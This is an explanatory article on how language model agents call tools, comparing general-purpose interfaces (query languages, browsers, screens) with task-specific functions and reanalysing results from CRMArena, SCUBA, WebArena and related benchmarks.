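# General-purpose and task-specific tools for language model agents: when each works, and for which models

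## How a language model calls a tool

A language model takes in text and generates text. On its own, it cannot read a company's accounts, send an email or look up today's weather, so developers give it tools. A tool is an operation that the model can request and that ordinary software outside the model performs. A language model agent is a program that runs a model in a loop, in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again until it stops.

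Tools range from general-purpose to task-specific. A general-purpose tool, such as a web browser, a database query language or a command line, can express almost any operation, but the model has to compose the right one itself. A task-specific tool is a function that performs one kind of operation or workflow, with the steps already written in code. Which kind works better for an agent depends on the task and, less obviously, on the model.

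### One call, from request to result

In an example from OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The developer has already described a weather tool to the model. The description gives the tool's name (`get_weather`), a sentence on what it does, and a list of its arguments, the values it needs to run. Here the arguments are `location`, a city and country, and `units`, either celsius or fahrenheit. The developer writes the list in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled data. OpenAI's software inserts the description into the model's context, the text the model receives before it generates anything. Every description therefore takes up space in the context and costs money, even if the model never calls the tool.

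The model now generates either an ordinary reply or a request for the tool. When people say the model "decides" to call a tool, they mean only that it generates a request instead of a reply. The request is a short structured message with the tool's name and argument values, such as `{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"location": "Paris, France"}}`. Developers call this function calling. By default the model may request no tool, one or several, but a developer can force or forbid a call.

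The tool has not run yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). The developer's program reads the message, runs the matching code and adds the result to the conversation as text, with an identifier that ties it to the request. The program then sends the tool descriptions, question, request and result back to the model. The model never receives the tool's code, so if the description is vague or wrong, the model can learn that only from the results.

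Once the temperature is in its context, the model can answer the user or request another tool. Anthropic describes an agent as a loop that runs the requested tool and continues as long as the model's response ends in a tool request. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer, reaches its length limit or refuses. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen et al., 2026) describes JSON requests of this sort as the standard pattern in deployed systems. When one call needs the output of another, each call takes a separate model turn, unless the model writes a script that calls several tools (programmatic tool calling).

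Each of these stages can go wrong. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* describes agents that call the wrong tool, call the right tool with the wrong arguments, make too few calls, or misread the result. Providers can prevent some of these errors mechanically. OpenAI's strict mode makes the model's output match the declared format, so an argument declared as a number will be a number. It doesn't ensure that the value is correct, and an order number in the right format may still not match any order.

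The developer doesn't have to write every description by hand, either. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard that lets a service offer its tools to a model by running a program called an MCP server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the AI application connects to each server, asks for its list of tools, and gets back names, descriptions and argument lists much like those above. It merges the lists for the model, forwards each request to the server that provides the tool, and returns the result. The model's part of the exchange stays the same, but the supply of tools has grown. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) cites a June 2025 survey that counted 17,845 MCP server projects on GitHub.

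### Trained formats and plain text

The weather example used native calling, in which the provider has trained the model on a particular format for tool requests. A developer can instead use prompt-based calling, in which the prompt describes the tools and a request format in ordinary text, the model writes its request as text, and the developer's code extracts the request.

The best-known plain-text form is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had a model alternate three kinds of line: a thought, in which the model reasons about what to do next without affecting anything outside itself; an action; and an observation, which is the text the action returns. The model, Google's large PaLM-540B, learned the pattern only from a few worked examples in the prompt. To answer questions from Wikipedia, it had three actions: search for a page, look up a string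 on the page, and finish with an answer.

On a fact-checking test, ReAct scored 60.9%, against 56.3% for reasoning without lookups and 58.9% for lookups without reasoning. On questions that combine facts from several pages, it scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning alone. The search action returned only the first five sentences of a page, and Yao and colleagues traced 23% of a sample of ReAct's failures on those questions to empty or useless search results, so the score partly reflects the quality of the tool.

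Agents still usually reason, act and observe in a loop, but with native calls in place of the text lines. Native calling, the format models are trained on, mostly works better for strong models. In *τ-bench*, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) found that native calling consistently beat text formats with the best models of the day. In the shop, GPT-3.5-turbo made 2.08 calls per task with nonexistent identifiers when it called natively, and 6.34 when it wrote bare actions as text. *MCPVerse* (2025), a test of agents on real MCP tools, reports that Claude-4-Sonnet scored 62.28 with native calls and 35.55 with prompt-based ones, even with few tools available, because with prompt-based calls it often invented the tools' responses instead of waiting for them. The other models in that comparison scored about the same with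 either format when few tools were available.

Small models are less predictable. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, was more accurate with tool descriptions in the prompt than with its trained format. Yet in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), the same model used up its allowed calls in 61% of table-reading episodes with a plain-text loop and in 8% with native calls. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because they use different measures on different tasks. But a study comparing two sets of tools has to use the same call format for both, or it may measure the effect of the format instead.

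### From the screen to the single function

Screen control is at the general end of the range. The model receives a picture or a text version of the screen and requests the clicks and keystrokes a person would make. With a command line, the model issues typed commands and can run any program on the machine. With a query language such as SQL, the common language of databases, it can ask almost any question about the data in a database, but it can't work with anything else.

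Endpoint wrappers are more specific. Most modern services have an API (application programming interface), a set of requests that other programs can use to interact with the service. Each request has its own address, or endpoint, and a developer can turn every endpoint into a tool. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues did this for several services, including Microsoft's Azure cloud, and produced more than 18,000 tools that took five or six arguments each on average. The most specific tools cover a whole workflow with one function. For example, Anthropic suggests replacing separate tools that list users, list events and create an event with a single `schedule_event` tool, which finds a free time and books it.

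Suppose someone asks an agent to find last week's unpaid invoices and send reminders, and two customers owe money.

With a browser, the agent opens the invoice page, sets a start date, sets an end date and filters for unpaid invoices. For each of the two invoices it finds, it opens the record to get the customer's address, opens a new email, fills it in and sends it. This takes twelve steps, and the agent can click the wrong button at any of them. With endpoint wrappers, it makes five calls: one to list invoices by date and status, two to fetch the customers' details and two to send the emails. With workflow functions, it makes three. It calls `find_unpaid_invoices` once with two dates, then calls `send_payment_reminder` twice, each time with an invoice number. The code in `send_payment_reminder` looks up the address, writes the email and sends it.

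Whatever tools it has, the model still has to work out which dates "last week" covers. The functions save it from clicking, copying addresses and writing letters, but they also limit what it can do. If one customer has disputed the bill and should get a different letter, the agent in the browser can write one, while `send_payment_reminder` can't unless its author planned for that case. A general tool does not always need many steps. A single SQL query could replace the first four browser steps and both address lookups, provided the model has the table names and the way the database marks an invoice as unpaid.

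### What a longer route costs

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure causes the whole task to fail, an agent completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. At p = 0.95, the probability of completing a 20-step task is about 0.36. At p = 0.99, the probability falls below one half once a task reaches 69 steps.

The estimate p^n is a simplification, and real agents can do better or worse than it predicts. They can do better because they recover from errors. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models on chains of up to 20 dependent API subtasks. The success rate on the 20-subtask chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the separate subtask rates. Part of that gap may arise because successful runs needed a median of only 14 calls for 20 nominal subtasks. But the tasks also start with a call that fails and returns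 an accurate error message, and a model that can use the message gets a second chance that p^n leaves out.

Errors also persist. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that this persistence makes success fall faster than p^n as tasks lengthen. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of short tasks, so p^n predicts about 33% on tasks four times as long, and the model solved 22.2%. However, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model solved 62.6% of the longer tasks, well above the predicted 30% or so. The formula is therefore better used as a baseline for comparison than to forecast how a particular model will do.

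The chance of at least one failure also grows when an agent repeats a task. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in τ-bench to measure the chance that an agent solves the same task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n trials. Six successes in eight trials give a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 0.54. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was under 25%. If every task had the same 61% chance, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so the model must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. The measure also separates models that solve similar shares of tasks at least once. In APIFlow-Bench, the share of tasks solved at least once in five tries differed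 by 7 points across the models, while the share solved all five times differed by 44 points.

The same calculation applies to the invoices. Let p be the chance that one browser step succeeds, and q the chance that one call to a workflow function succeeds. Three calls are more likely to all succeed than twelve browser steps when q^3 > p^12, or equivalently when q > p^4.

| Chance per browser step (p) | Twelve browser steps (p^12) | Three function calls, if q equals p (p^3) | Break-even q (p^4) |
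|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

A model that gets 98% of its browser steps right must get more than about 92% of its function calls right before functions raise its success rate. A model that gets 85% of its steps right needs only about 52%. If each model handles a function call as well as it handles a click, functions raise the 98% model's success rate by 16 points and the 85% model's by 47. The gain is smaller for very poor models, which often fail to complete even three calls, but their break-even point is lower still, and functions should never reduce their success rate.

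By this calculation, weaker models, those with lower success rates on the same tasks before the specific tools are added, have the most to gain from those tools and the least to lose. But in CRMArena, a 2024 study by Salesforce, several of the weaker models did worse with hand-written functions than with general query tools. For the calculation to produce that result, a model at 0.85 would have to fail nearly half its calls to functions written to make the job easier.

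## The CRMArena experiment: query languages against hand-written functions

Customer relationship management (CRM) software holds a company's records of its customers, their orders and their complaints. In *CRMArena* (2024), Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues at Salesforce, a large supplier of CRM software, gave language model agents the same customer-service questions with two kinds of tools, general query languages and hand-written functions. They released the study in November 2024 and added two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, in February 2025. All the models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do today. The comparison of tools is still useful, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers drew.

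### The simulated company

Huang and colleagues filled a real Salesforce system with the records of an invented company that sells to consumers. The records belong to 16 linked types, which Salesforce calls objects, including accounts, orders, products, support cases and emails. A case, for instance, links to a customer and to a log of every change made to it. The system holds 977 cases, 2,071 orders and 3,234 emails. The researchers generated the data with GPT-4o and shaped it with variables that appear in no record, such as how readily a customer complains. Ten people who use Salesforce daily at work tried the system, and nine rated it realistic or very realistic.

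CRMArena tests agents on nine tasks that a service employee, analyst or manager might do, with 130 questions per task, or 1,170 in all. In eight tasks, the agent's answer is usually the identifier of a record and must match the correct answer exactly. The ninth task consists of questions about the company's help articles, scored by how many words the agent's answer shares with the correct one. The overall score is the average over the nine tasks.

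### One question, two sets of tools

The general tools let agents run queries in two languages. Like SQL queries, SOQL (Salesforce Object Query Language) queries specify an object, the fields to return and the conditions the records must meet. SOSL (Salesforce Object Search Language) searches for keywords across many objects at once, which suits emails and help articles. The agents worked in the ReAct format, and the prompt described the objects, their fields and the links between them.

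The specific tools were Python functions that run fixed queries or calculations. Huang and colleagues count 27, but their appendix lists 25, including the one that submits the answer. With these tools, the agent could not write its own queries, and the researchers hid the links between objects from it.

Take a question built from one of the study's templates: in the second quarter of 2021, which employee managed more than two cases and had the fewest transfers? A transfer happens when a case passes from one employee to another. (The study calls the employees "agents", so the function names do too.)

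With queries, the model has to work out that a case record names only its present owner, and that the transfers are in the case history. A first query might look like this, with simplified field names:

`SELECT CaseId, OldValue, NewValue FROM CaseHistory WHERE Field = 'Owner' AND CreatedDate >= 2021-04-01T00:00:00Z AND CreatedDate < 2021-07-01T00:00:00Z`

The result is a list of ownership changes. The model still has to find how many cases each employee managed, drop everyone with two or fewer, and count the remaining employees' transfers. It can write further queries for this or count the rows itself.

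With functions, the same question takes six calls:

1. `get_period` turns "Q2" and 2021 into a start date and an end date.
2. `get_agent_handled_cases_by_period` takes the two dates and returns the number of cases each employee handled.
3. `get_qualified_agent_ids_by_case_count` takes those numbers and the threshold of two, and returns the employees above it.
4. `get_agent_transferred_cases_by_period` takes the dates and the remaining employees, and returns each one's number of transfers.
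5. `find_id_with_min_value` takes those numbers and returns the employee with the lowest.
6. `submit` hands in the answer.

The model does no arithmetic here and doesn't need to know anything about the database, but it has to copy data from one function call to the next. The second call returns a list of employees and numbers, which the model must reproduce in full, without error, as an argument to the third call. Each of these functions covers only part of a workflow and does less in one call than `send_payment_reminder` did in the invoice example.

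### Gains for some models, losses for others

The table gives the overall scores, ordered by how well each model did with queries.

| Model | Queries (ReAct), % | Functions, % | Change | Call format with functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 57.7 | 64.3 | +6.6 | prompt-based |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 54.4 | +16.2 | native |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.1 | 9.0 | −26.1 | prompt-based |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.3 | 41.8 | +7.5 | native |
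| Llama 3.1 405B | 33.8 | 51.3 | +17.5 | prompt-based |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.3 | 19.5 | −8.8 | native |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.8 | 41.1 | +13.3 | prompt-based |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 17.3 | 15.1 | −2.2 | native |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1 | 0.0 | −3.1 | prompt-based |

Four of the five strongest models did better with the hand-written functions than with query languages, while three of the four weakest did worse. Huang and colleagues concluded that "weaker models may not be able to properly utilize the functions".

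In this table, however, a model's score with queries is a poor predictor of its score with functions. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B were half a point apart with queries and more than 21 points apart with functions. DeepSeek-R1 was the third-best model with queries and the second-worst with functions, which Huang and colleagues attribute to poor adherence to instructions and difficulty adjusting its responses to external feedback. o1 scored higher with queries alone than any other model did with functions. A model's skill at calling functions therefore seems to be partly separate from its skill at the tasks.

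The preprint and conference versions of this study have different headline figures. The preprint's abstract puts the best agents below 40% with ReAct and below 55% with functions, based on GPT-4o's scores of 38.2% and 54.4%. The abstract of the conference version (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, April 2025) gives 58% and 65%, based on o1's scores of 57.7% and 64.3%. The later figures come from a stronger model on the same test.

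### Which tasks the functions helped

The averages hide large and opposite changes in single tasks. Each cell below gives the score with queries and then with functions.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign a new case to the best employee | 70.0 → 60.0 | 62.9 → 4.6 | 81.5 → 16.2 | 40.8 → 0.8 |
| Find the employee with the longest or shortest handling time | 39.2 → 47.7 | 20.0 → 33.1 | 22.3 → 31.5 | 36.9 → 10.8 |
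| Find the employee with the most or fewest transfers | 22.3 → 81.5 | 11.5 → 82.3 | 15.4 → 64.6 | 25.4 → 10.8 |
| Find the product a customer means | 30.8 → 46.2 | 52.3 → 52.3 | 33.9 → 50.0 | 31.5 → 17.7 |
| Identify a breach of company policy | 35.4 → 39.2 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 34.6 → 26.9 | 24.6 → 13.8 |
| Answer from the help articles | 50.2 → 30.4 | 45.0 → 40.5 | 55.3 → 47.6 | 52.8 → 39.7 |
| Find a product's most common problem | 64.6 → 97.7 | 43.9 → 69.2 | 34.6 → 95.4 | 30.0 → 60.0 |
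| Find the month with unusually many cases | 20.9 → 27.7 | 20.8 → 26.9 | 13.9 → 86.9 | 6.2 → 0.0 |
| Find the region that closes cases fastest | 10.8 → 59.2 | 21.5 → 36.9 | 13.1 → 42.3 | 6.2 → 21.5 |

The functions helped most on tasks that involve counting and averaging. `get_issue_counts`, for example, counts the reports of each problem with a product, so the model only has to find the product, set the dates and pick the problem with the most reports. Even GPT-4o-mini doubled its score on that task.

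On case routing, by contrast, every model that could do the task at all with queries did worse with functions, including o1, which fell from 70.0 to 60.8. The routing policy assigns a case to the employee who has closed the most cases about the most similar problem, with product experience and then current workload as tie-breakers. In SOQL, one query can count closed cases by employee. With the functions, the model has to take the cases returned by `get_cases` and pass them to `get_agents_with_max_cases` as an argument. Copying a long list of cases may have caused the drop, but the published scores aren't enough to tell. Every model except Claude 3 Sonnet also did worse with functions on the help-article task, where `search_knowledge_articles` takes a search term, while an agent with SOSL could phrase the search as it liked.

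The functions also cost more. With functions instead of queries, GPT-4o's turns per question rose from 5.4 to 6.8 and its average cost from $0.182 to $0.305. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 6.9 turns to 8.1 and from $0.228 to $0.371. GPT-4o's higher success rate with functions did not make up for the extra cost. Dividing cost by score gives about 56 cents per success with functions and 48 cents with queries. Functions did not make GPT-4o more consistent either. In ten runs of each question, its pass^k fell at nearly the same rate with either set of tools.

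In the p^n calculation, weaker models had the most to gain because specific tools were assumed to reduce the number of steps. In CRMArena they increased it, from 5.4 queries to 6.8 function calls. A model whose queries succeed 85% of the time would therefore need its function calls to succeed about 88% of the time to break even. If both succeed 85% of the time, the chance of finishing falls from about 42% with queries to 33% with function calls. A weaker model could therefore do worse with functions even if its calls were as reliable as its queries.

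### Questions with no answer

Some of CRMArena's questions have no correct record behind them, and the right response is "None". Huang and colleagues published separate scores on these questions for five tasks (handling time, transfers, product lookup, policy breaches and most common problem). The percentages are consistent with 39 such questions among each task's 130, so each model's score can be split into questions that had an answer and questions that didn't. The split below is reconstructed from the published percentages and matches all of them except one, which is off by a rounding error.

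| Model | Answerable, queries | Answerable, functions | Unanswerable, queries | Unanswerable, functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23% | 59% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 40% | 44% | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7% | 30% | 82% | 5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1% | 17% | 85% | 34% |

On questions that had an answer, all four models did better with functions, and the two weaker ones scored several times higher. Their losses on these five tasks come entirely from the unanswerable questions.

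When the weaker models had only queries, they probably often answered "None" because their queries failed rather than out of caution. The first column shows that Claude 3 Sonnet found the answer to only about one answerable question in a hundred. The prompt told the agent to return "None" if it found no matching record, and a badly written query often finds no records. A program that always submitted "None" would score 30% on each of these tasks, slightly more than either weaker model averaged across the five when using queries.

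This explains all of Claude 3 Sonnet's overall loss, since its average on the other four tasks barely changed. It explains less than half of GPT-4o-mini's, because that model also lost 40 points on case routing and 13 on the help articles. It doesn't explain DeepSeek-R1's loss, because that model scored 46.9% at finding the most common problem with queries and zero with functions, so with functions it got no answers of either sort right. Two of the clearer losses are therefore real. But functions also helped two weaker models find far more of the answers that existed, so it is too simple to say that functions make weaker models worse.

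### Swapping functions back for queries

Huang and colleagues also tested which functions mattered. They sorted the functions by whether they only run a query or also calculate something, and by whether they need another function's output. For each of the four resulting classes, they took four pairs of a function and a task, and replaced the function with two general ones, `execute_soql` and `execute_sosl`. The table shows how the score changed; a negative number means the original function had been helping.

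| Functions removed | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query only, needs no earlier output | −6.6 | −6.9 | +2.3 |
| Query only, needs earlier output | −2.9 | +3.0 | +7.5 |
| Calculation, needs no earlier output | −9.4 | +4.6 | −3.3 |
| Calculation, needs earlier output | −26.7 | +4.0 | +3.3 |

GPT-4o scored lower in every row, and its score fell by far the most when functions such as `calculate_average_handle_time`, which work on the results of earlier calls, were removed. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, did slightly better without them. The calculation functions that need no earlier output all turn phrases like "the past six weeks" into start dates, and GPT-4o-mini also did better without those.

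This is better evidence than the main comparison, because the model kept the rest of its functions and only one thing changed at a time. But it is weaker evidence of harm than the main table suggests. The weaker models' scores moved by 2.3 to 7.5 points in either direction, on four pairs per class, and two of the eight changes favoured keeping the functions. Some of the gains may again come from queries that found nothing on questions with no answer.

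### What else changed along with the tools

The main comparison was between two whole set-ups, which differed in more than the tools.

The ReAct prompt required the model to write its reasoning before every query, while the prompt for functions asked only for a tool call each time. This difference may explain much of why GPT-4o-mini scored lower with functions (19.5%) than with ReAct queries (28.3%), since it scored only 16.7% when it wrote queries without reasoning, a format called Act. Claude 3 Sonnet scored about the same on queries with or without reasoning, so this can't explain the results for every model.

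The call format also differed between models. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the two Claude models used native calls. Huang and colleagues tried native calls with the Llama models, but these performed poorly, so they reported the prompt-based results instead. They also ran o1 and DeepSeek-R1 with prompt-based calls. The gap between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B is the best evidence that general strength and function-calling ability don't always go together, but the difference in format may explain some of that gap.

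The agents with functions also lost the description of the database, and with it any way to work around a function that didn't fit the task. An agent with queries can try a different query after an unhelpful result. The losses on case routing look like what would happen if the available functions suited the task badly.

The comparison also favours the functions because the same people wrote the functions and the questions. `get_qualified_agent_ids_by_case_count` exists because the question templates ask for employees who managed more than a certain number of cases. Real users ask questions that nobody planned for, and the gains in CRMArena don't measure how well the functions would handle those.

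Salesforce's *Better LLM Agents for CRM Tasks* describes a follow-up test in which researchers gave an agent based on GPT-4o one function for each of five tasks. Each function covered the whole workflow. For example, `find_agent_with_handle_time` takes two dates, a minimum number of cases and a choice of longest or shortest, and returns the matching employee. Success on the five tasks rose from 33% with raw queries to about 91%. This was a much bigger gain than GPT-4o made with CRMArena's functions, which each covered only part of a workflow, though the two experiments used different sets of tasks.

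The researchers then tried three tasks that the functions did not cover, with the functions and raw queries both available.

| What the agent received in addition to raw queries | Success on three uncovered tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% |
| The functions' names and descriptions | 31% |
| The same, plus smaller sub-functions | 32% |
| The functions' full source code | 48% |
| Source code of functions rebuilt from smaller parts, with errors | 34% |
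| A worked example of a similar task, in plain words | 54% |
| A worked example with the actual queries | 72% |

The functions were of no use outside the tasks they were built for, but the code inside them was useful because the agent could read how an expert had queried the database and write similar queries. GPT-4o had written the sub-functions, and some contained errors, so rebuilding the code from them removed most of the gain. A single worked example gave the best result, and it takes much less effort to write than a general function.

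This suggests that the agents with raw queries failed largely because they lacked knowledge of the query languages and the data. Salesforce reports that they typically wrote invalid SOQL, which is similar but not identical to SQL. They also confused related objects, such as an order item and a price book entry, and searched text with SOQL where SOSL would have been better, which returned far too many results. Either a function or a description can supply the missing knowledge, but a description still works when the question changes.

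### CRM benchmarks since CRMArena

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), the larger successor, extended the tests to sales and price quotes, and to companies that sell to other businesses, with 19 tasks, 25 objects and 4,280 questions. It did not repeat the comparison, because every agent used SOQL and SOSL in the ReAct format and none had hand-written functions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 58.3% of the tasks for companies that sell to consumers when it received the whole request at once, and 30.0% when it had to get the details from a simulated user over several turns. In 9 of 20 failed conversations the researchers examined, the agent had not gathered all the information it needed.

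CRMArena-Pro left out DeepSeek-R1 because of its poor result on CRMArena. That is an odd reason, since the model did poorly with the hand-written functions, which CRMArena-Pro doesn't have, and beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet with queries.

Training can also supply the missing knowledge, so that a weak model with general tools can do this kind of work well without hand-written functions. In *CRMWeaver*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on CRMArena's environment and tested it on CRMArena-Pro. The model had only query tools, a date calculator and a way to submit answers. Training raised its average score from about 20 to 54.5 on tasks for business customers and 55.3 on tasks for consumers. Adding a store of written guidelines from similar solved problems raised the scores to 55.6 and 57.1, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

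No one has publicly repeated the comparison on CRMArena with modern models. In July 2026 Salesforce's *CRMArena Leaderboard* still listed only models from the study, with o1 on top at 64.3. (Two of its tables show o1's result under Claude 3.5 Sonnet's name.) *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reuses CRMArena's data to test how well models build agents that answer a company's questions. Agents built by Claude Opus 5 scored up to 80, while those built by GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 scored about 1. These scores can't be compared with CRMArena's because a language model does the judging and only the worst of three builds counts for each question.

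The newest benchmarks use task-specific tools throughout, and check what the agent did to the records as well as what it said. *Salesforce Koa* (2026) describes one with 97 tasks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, December 2026) has 555, in which the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records through tools with declared argument types. The agent solves a task only if it passes every applicable check, such as making the right calls, using the right arguments, reaching the right final state and taking no forbidden action. In one run the agent's reply and its list of actions both looked correct, but it had checked out the same purchase twice, leaving the customer with 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

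Sixteen systems solved between 64.32% and 83.60% of these tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash came first and solved 78.20% of the tasks in all three runs. Its full run cost $16.12, while that of second-place Claude Opus 5 cost $191.00. The weakest systems, GPT-4.1 Nano and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B, solved nearly two thirds of the tasks with specific tools. But Banerjee and colleagues deliberately gave every system the same kind of interface, so their results can't show whether any would have done better or worse with raw queries.

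The agents in these comparisons all used Salesforce's API, while CRMArena's human experts reached the same records by clicking through its ordinary pages. *SCUBA* (2025) tests agents on those pages with 300 tasks.

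## Screens and browsers as an interface for agents

Almost every program has a screen interface, so an agent that can operate one can in principle use almost any program. But this takes many steps. In the browser example, two invoice reminders took twelve. The display is also designed for people, who watch it continuously, while an agent gets only one still observation between actions.

### One step, from observation to result

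The agent observes the screen or page as a screenshot, page source or an accessibility tree. Page source is the code behind a web page, which the browser turns into a tree of elements called the document object model (DOM). Software can extract a text list of links, buttons and fields from the DOM. An accessibility tree is a similar list that applications supply for screen readers and other assistive software, with each control's role, name, value and current state.

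A screenshot doesn't show content below the edge of the window or inside a closed menu. An accessibility tree contains only what the application exposes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Hybrid Computer Use* that custom-drawn content may have no entries and items in a long list may be missing until the program displays them.

Hidden information of this kind can lead an agent to a confident wrong answer. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that had to count one user's commits (saved changes) to a project on GitLab, a code-hosting site. The commits were far down a long page. The agent scrolled until its 15 steps ran out, then answered that the user had made none.

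Next, the model picks an element. It gives the coordinates of the point to click if it has only a screenshot, or the element's number if it has a text list. Some systems combine the two by drawing numbered boxes over the controls in the screenshot, a technique called set-of-mark. The usual error is to click the wrong element, because the coordinates are slightly off or the model has confused two controls. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, give unlabeled icons and near-identical options as causes.

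The agent's software then performs the click, the keystrokes or the scrolling, but by this time the page may have changed. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on long desktop jobs, describes a hotel-booking task in which a promotional pop-up that a person would easily close keeps moving across the page. The agent found the close button in the screenshot, but the pop-up had moved by the time the agent clicked.

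An agent learns the result of an action only from its next observation, so it can miss a confirmation message that appears and vanishes between two screenshots. Agents also sometimes fail to check the result. In an expense-claim task, Yuan and colleagues watched an agent read the account codes, compare the bank charges and submit the report without confirming that the submitted claim was complete and correct.

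An agent can also lose track of its task over many steps. In *SCUBA*, the model's input at each step contained its past actions but only the current screen, so it no longer had the text of earlier pages. Keeping more history doesn't solve the whole problem. In a purchasing task in OSWorld 2.0, a chat message changes the rules while the agent is reading another request, and the agent continues under the old rules. The models in that test spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from or repairing mistakes.

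Every observation also uses tokens, the pieces of text or image that a model processes and that providers charge for. In SCUBA, Claude Sonnet 4 used about 13,000 tokens per step when it worked from screenshots alone. With marked screenshots and page text in a browser, it used about 14,700 per step but needed 24 steps instead of 35, so the total per task fell from about 458,000 tokens to 353,000 and the cost from $1.44 to $1.16. A more detailed description of the page can therefore cost less overall if it saves enough steps.

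### Salesforce work from pixels and from page source

The 300 tasks in *SCUBA* come from interviews with Salesforce users, and unlike CRMArena's questions, many require the agent to change records or settings. In one task, the agent must create a sales territory with three selection rules, which takes a person 31 steps on 8 pages. A program checks the state of the system after each run.

GPT-5 completed 51.3% of the tasks with marked screenshots and page text, and 39.0% with plain screenshots and a second model to find the coordinates. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 34.7% in the browser set-up and 27.0% from screenshots alone. Two small open models trained for screen control, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and OpenCUA-7B, completed 2.7% and 0.7%.

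Page source had an advantage, but using it took preparation that screenshots did not need. The standard software for extracting page elements missed some of Salesforce's controls, which made many tasks impossible, so the researchers rewrote much of it.

Both approaches improved when the agents received a recording of how a person had done the same task or a similar one. Claude Sonnet 4 rose to 47.7% from screenshots and to 46.2% in the browser, which nearly closed the gap between them. The percentages with recordings are consistent with 260 tasks instead of 300, so the scores with and without recordings may not cover exactly the same tasks. Much of what the agents lacked was therefore knowledge of Salesforce, as with the query-writing agents. The recordings mostly improved planning, and clicks in the wrong place remained a problem.

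### Browsing, API calls or both

An agent can often do a task more directly through a service's API than through its website. Song and colleagues compared the two methods on WebArena, a test that uses copies of a code-hosting site, a map, a shop, the shop's administration pages and a forum modelled on Reddit. All their agents used GPT-4o. The browsing agent worked from the accessibility tree. The API agent used the API's documentation to write Python code that sent requests to each site. A third agent could use either method at every step.

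The API agent had no hand-written functions. On sites with more than 100 endpoints, it received a list with a one-line description of each and looked up the details of the ones it selected. It answered the question about commits with three lines of code.

| Site | API endpoints | Browsing only, % | API calls only, % | Both, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 988 | 12.8 | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Map | 53 | 20.2 | 45.4 | 45.9 |
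| Shop | 556 | 10.2 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| Shop administration | 556 | 22.0 | 20.3 | 41.2 |
| Forum | 31 | 10.4 | 18.9 | 51.9 |
| Tasks across several sites | | 10.4 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| Average | | 14.8 | 29.2 | 38.9 |

On the code-hosting site and the map, where the API covered most of what the tasks needed, adding a browser raised the agent's score by about half a point. Almost all of the mixture's advantage came from the forum and the administration pages. Song and colleagues examined 100 of the API agent's tasks and found that half had no solution through the API alone. The agent solved 33 of the other 50. It was limited more by coverage, the share of necessary operations its tools could perform, than by its skill at calling them. The forum originally had only 18 endpoints, and the API agent's score there doubled from 9.4% to 18.9% after the researchers wrote 13 more.

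The mixed agent solved tasks that neither the browsing agent nor the API agent solved alone. On the forum, choosing the better of those two for each task would have solved at most 29.3% of the tasks, while the mixed agent solved 51.9%. One task on the administration pages was to delete a product's negative reviews. The API had no endpoint for reviews, and the route through the browser was too long. The mixed agent got the product's address through the API, then opened that page in the browser and deleted the reviews. Across all tasks, the mixed agent used both routes 77.7% of the time.

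A wider choice of tools can also lead an agent to pick the wrong one. When asked for the email address of a project's most active contributor, the API agent needed one call, but the mixed agent, which could use both the API and a browser, tried only the browser and ran out of steps.

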